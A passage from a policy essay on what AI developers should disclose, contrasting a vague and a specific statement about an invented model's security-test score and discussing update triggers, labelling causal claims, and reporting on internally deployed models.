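The same difference can appear in a statement about an ability. Suppose a developer releases an invented model, Heron 2, with a new scaffold, and its score on a security test is 60, compared with 20 for Heron 1 in the old scaffold. The developer could publish this:

> Heron 2 is our most capable model yet, with a security test score of 60, up from 20. This gain reflects broad advances in reasoning, coding and autonomy, and improvements throughout our training process. We trained Heron 2 on public, licensed and synthetic data, which we filtered for quality and safety. We did not explicitly train it to attack computer systems. We take the risks of such skills seriously, and internal and external experts tested the model extensively before its release. We will continue to monitor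 its performance, strengthen our safeguards and share what we learn with customers, researchers and the wider security community.

Or it could use the same number of words, 113, for this:

> Heron 2 scored 60 on a 100-task security test with a new scaffold, up from Heron 1's 20 with the old one. Each model had five attempts and $20 of computing per task. Heron 2 scores 35 with the old scaffold, and Heron 1 scores 30 with the new one. Heron 2's training included tasks on finding security flaws but none on exploiting them. We used Kestrel 3, an open model, to write worked answers for the flaw-finding tasks. Eight of the test tasks were in Heron 2's training data, and it scores 57 excluding those. Before training, we forecast a score of 40 with the new scaffold. We first saw scores above 50 in March. We suspect that the flaw-finding practice caused most of the model's gain, but we have not tested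 this.

Every sentence of the first statement could be true of the same model. Even the denial is accurate, because practice at finding flaws isn't explicit training to attack computers.

Suppose a company needs a score of at least 50 and plans to run the model in its own scaffold, which resembles the old one. After reading the first statement, it would probably buy Heron 2. After reading the second, it would expect a score nearer 35, so it should either adopt the new scaffold or choose another model. It could also see that overlap with the training data made little difference to the score, since Heron 2 solved all eight overlapping tasks and 52 of the other 92 (57%).

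If Heron 2's developer disclosed that it trained Heron 2 on Kestrel 3's answers, an insurer that already covers several products trained on those answers could take this into account and limit its total exposure. If someone later found that Kestrel 3 wrote insecure code, Heron 2's customers would know to check for the same fault.

A regulator would notice that the developer trained the model on tasks close to a dangerous ability and that the score was 20 points above the forecast. It could ask for tests of whether Heron 2 can exploit the flaws it finds, and for more frequent testing during the next training run. The first statement gives the regulator no particular reason to ask for either.

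A novelist still can't tell from the second statement whether Heron 2 was trained on their book. A rival would learn the name of a teacher model and that practice at finding flaws might help, but would still have to design the tasks.

### Updates and guesses

A statement that was accurate when published can become wrong as the model changes. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers review their register entries twice a year and file a complete new one when a model's size, training compute or amount of data rises by 20%. This threshold limits paperwork, but extra training that adds only 1% to the compute could greatly change an ability without triggering a new entry. They therefore also suggest a trigger based on dangerous abilities, although they note that reliable tests for these don't yet exist.

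A developer should update a statement about one ability when something the statement reports changes. Heron's developer should do so if it finds more overlap, discovers an unlisted teacher, learns that its explanation was wrong, or releases a scaffold or model version that moves the score by more than the test's margin of error. It should date each version of the statement and keep the old ones online, so that customers can find the one that applied when they bought the model. If nothing has changed at the regular review, one sentence saying so is enough.

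Developers also need a consistent way to mark guesses, such as labeling each claim about a cause as measured, inferred or asserted. Heron 2's scores in the two scaffolds are measured, but the claim about flaw-finding practice is only asserted, because the developer gives no evidence for it. As in STREAM, the developer should also say what evidence would change its mind. Here, the explanation would be wrong if a copy of Heron 2 trained without the flaw-finding tasks still scored about 35 in the old scaffold.

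When a developer leaves a question unanswered, it should explain why, because readers should draw different conclusions from "we did not check", "we checked and could not tell" and "we know but are withholding this for safety". In the last case, an independent body should confirm that it has seen the withheld information.

### Models used only inside the company

Developers use some of their most capable models internally before releasing them, and may never release others. These models can write training data, run experiments and help build their successors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on their internal use whenever it changes significantly, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Each report would cover how internal models are related to public ones, how their abilities differ,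 what work the internal models do and how closely people supervise them. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details.

Charnock and colleagues pick four priorities for developers that can't answer everything: the behaviour a developer monitors for, the gap in abilities between internal and public models, safeguards, and human review of changes to training. The four don't include how internal models are related to public ones, which matters more for explaining abilities. An unreleased model may be the main teacher of a public one, and the EU's form lets a developer describe such a teacher in general terms. If a released model learned from an internal one, the developer should use its public statement to give the internal model a fixed name, describe what that model wrote, and name any public model it was built from.

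If the developer hasn't released any model that learned from the internal one, regulators should still receive all eight facts in the 90-day report. The public should get a brief notice when the model gains a major dangerous ability, as Ball and Kokotajlo propose. Details of the model's lineage could reveal a new pre-training run to rivals, so Charnock and colleagues would give those details to regulators and auditors first and publish them after a short delay.

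Developers have already shown that some of this is practical. Before releasing Mythos, Anthropic published its test results, including a large improvement in cyber skills. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint review of the risks. Future reviewers could also ask for records of what those models contributed to the training of their successors.
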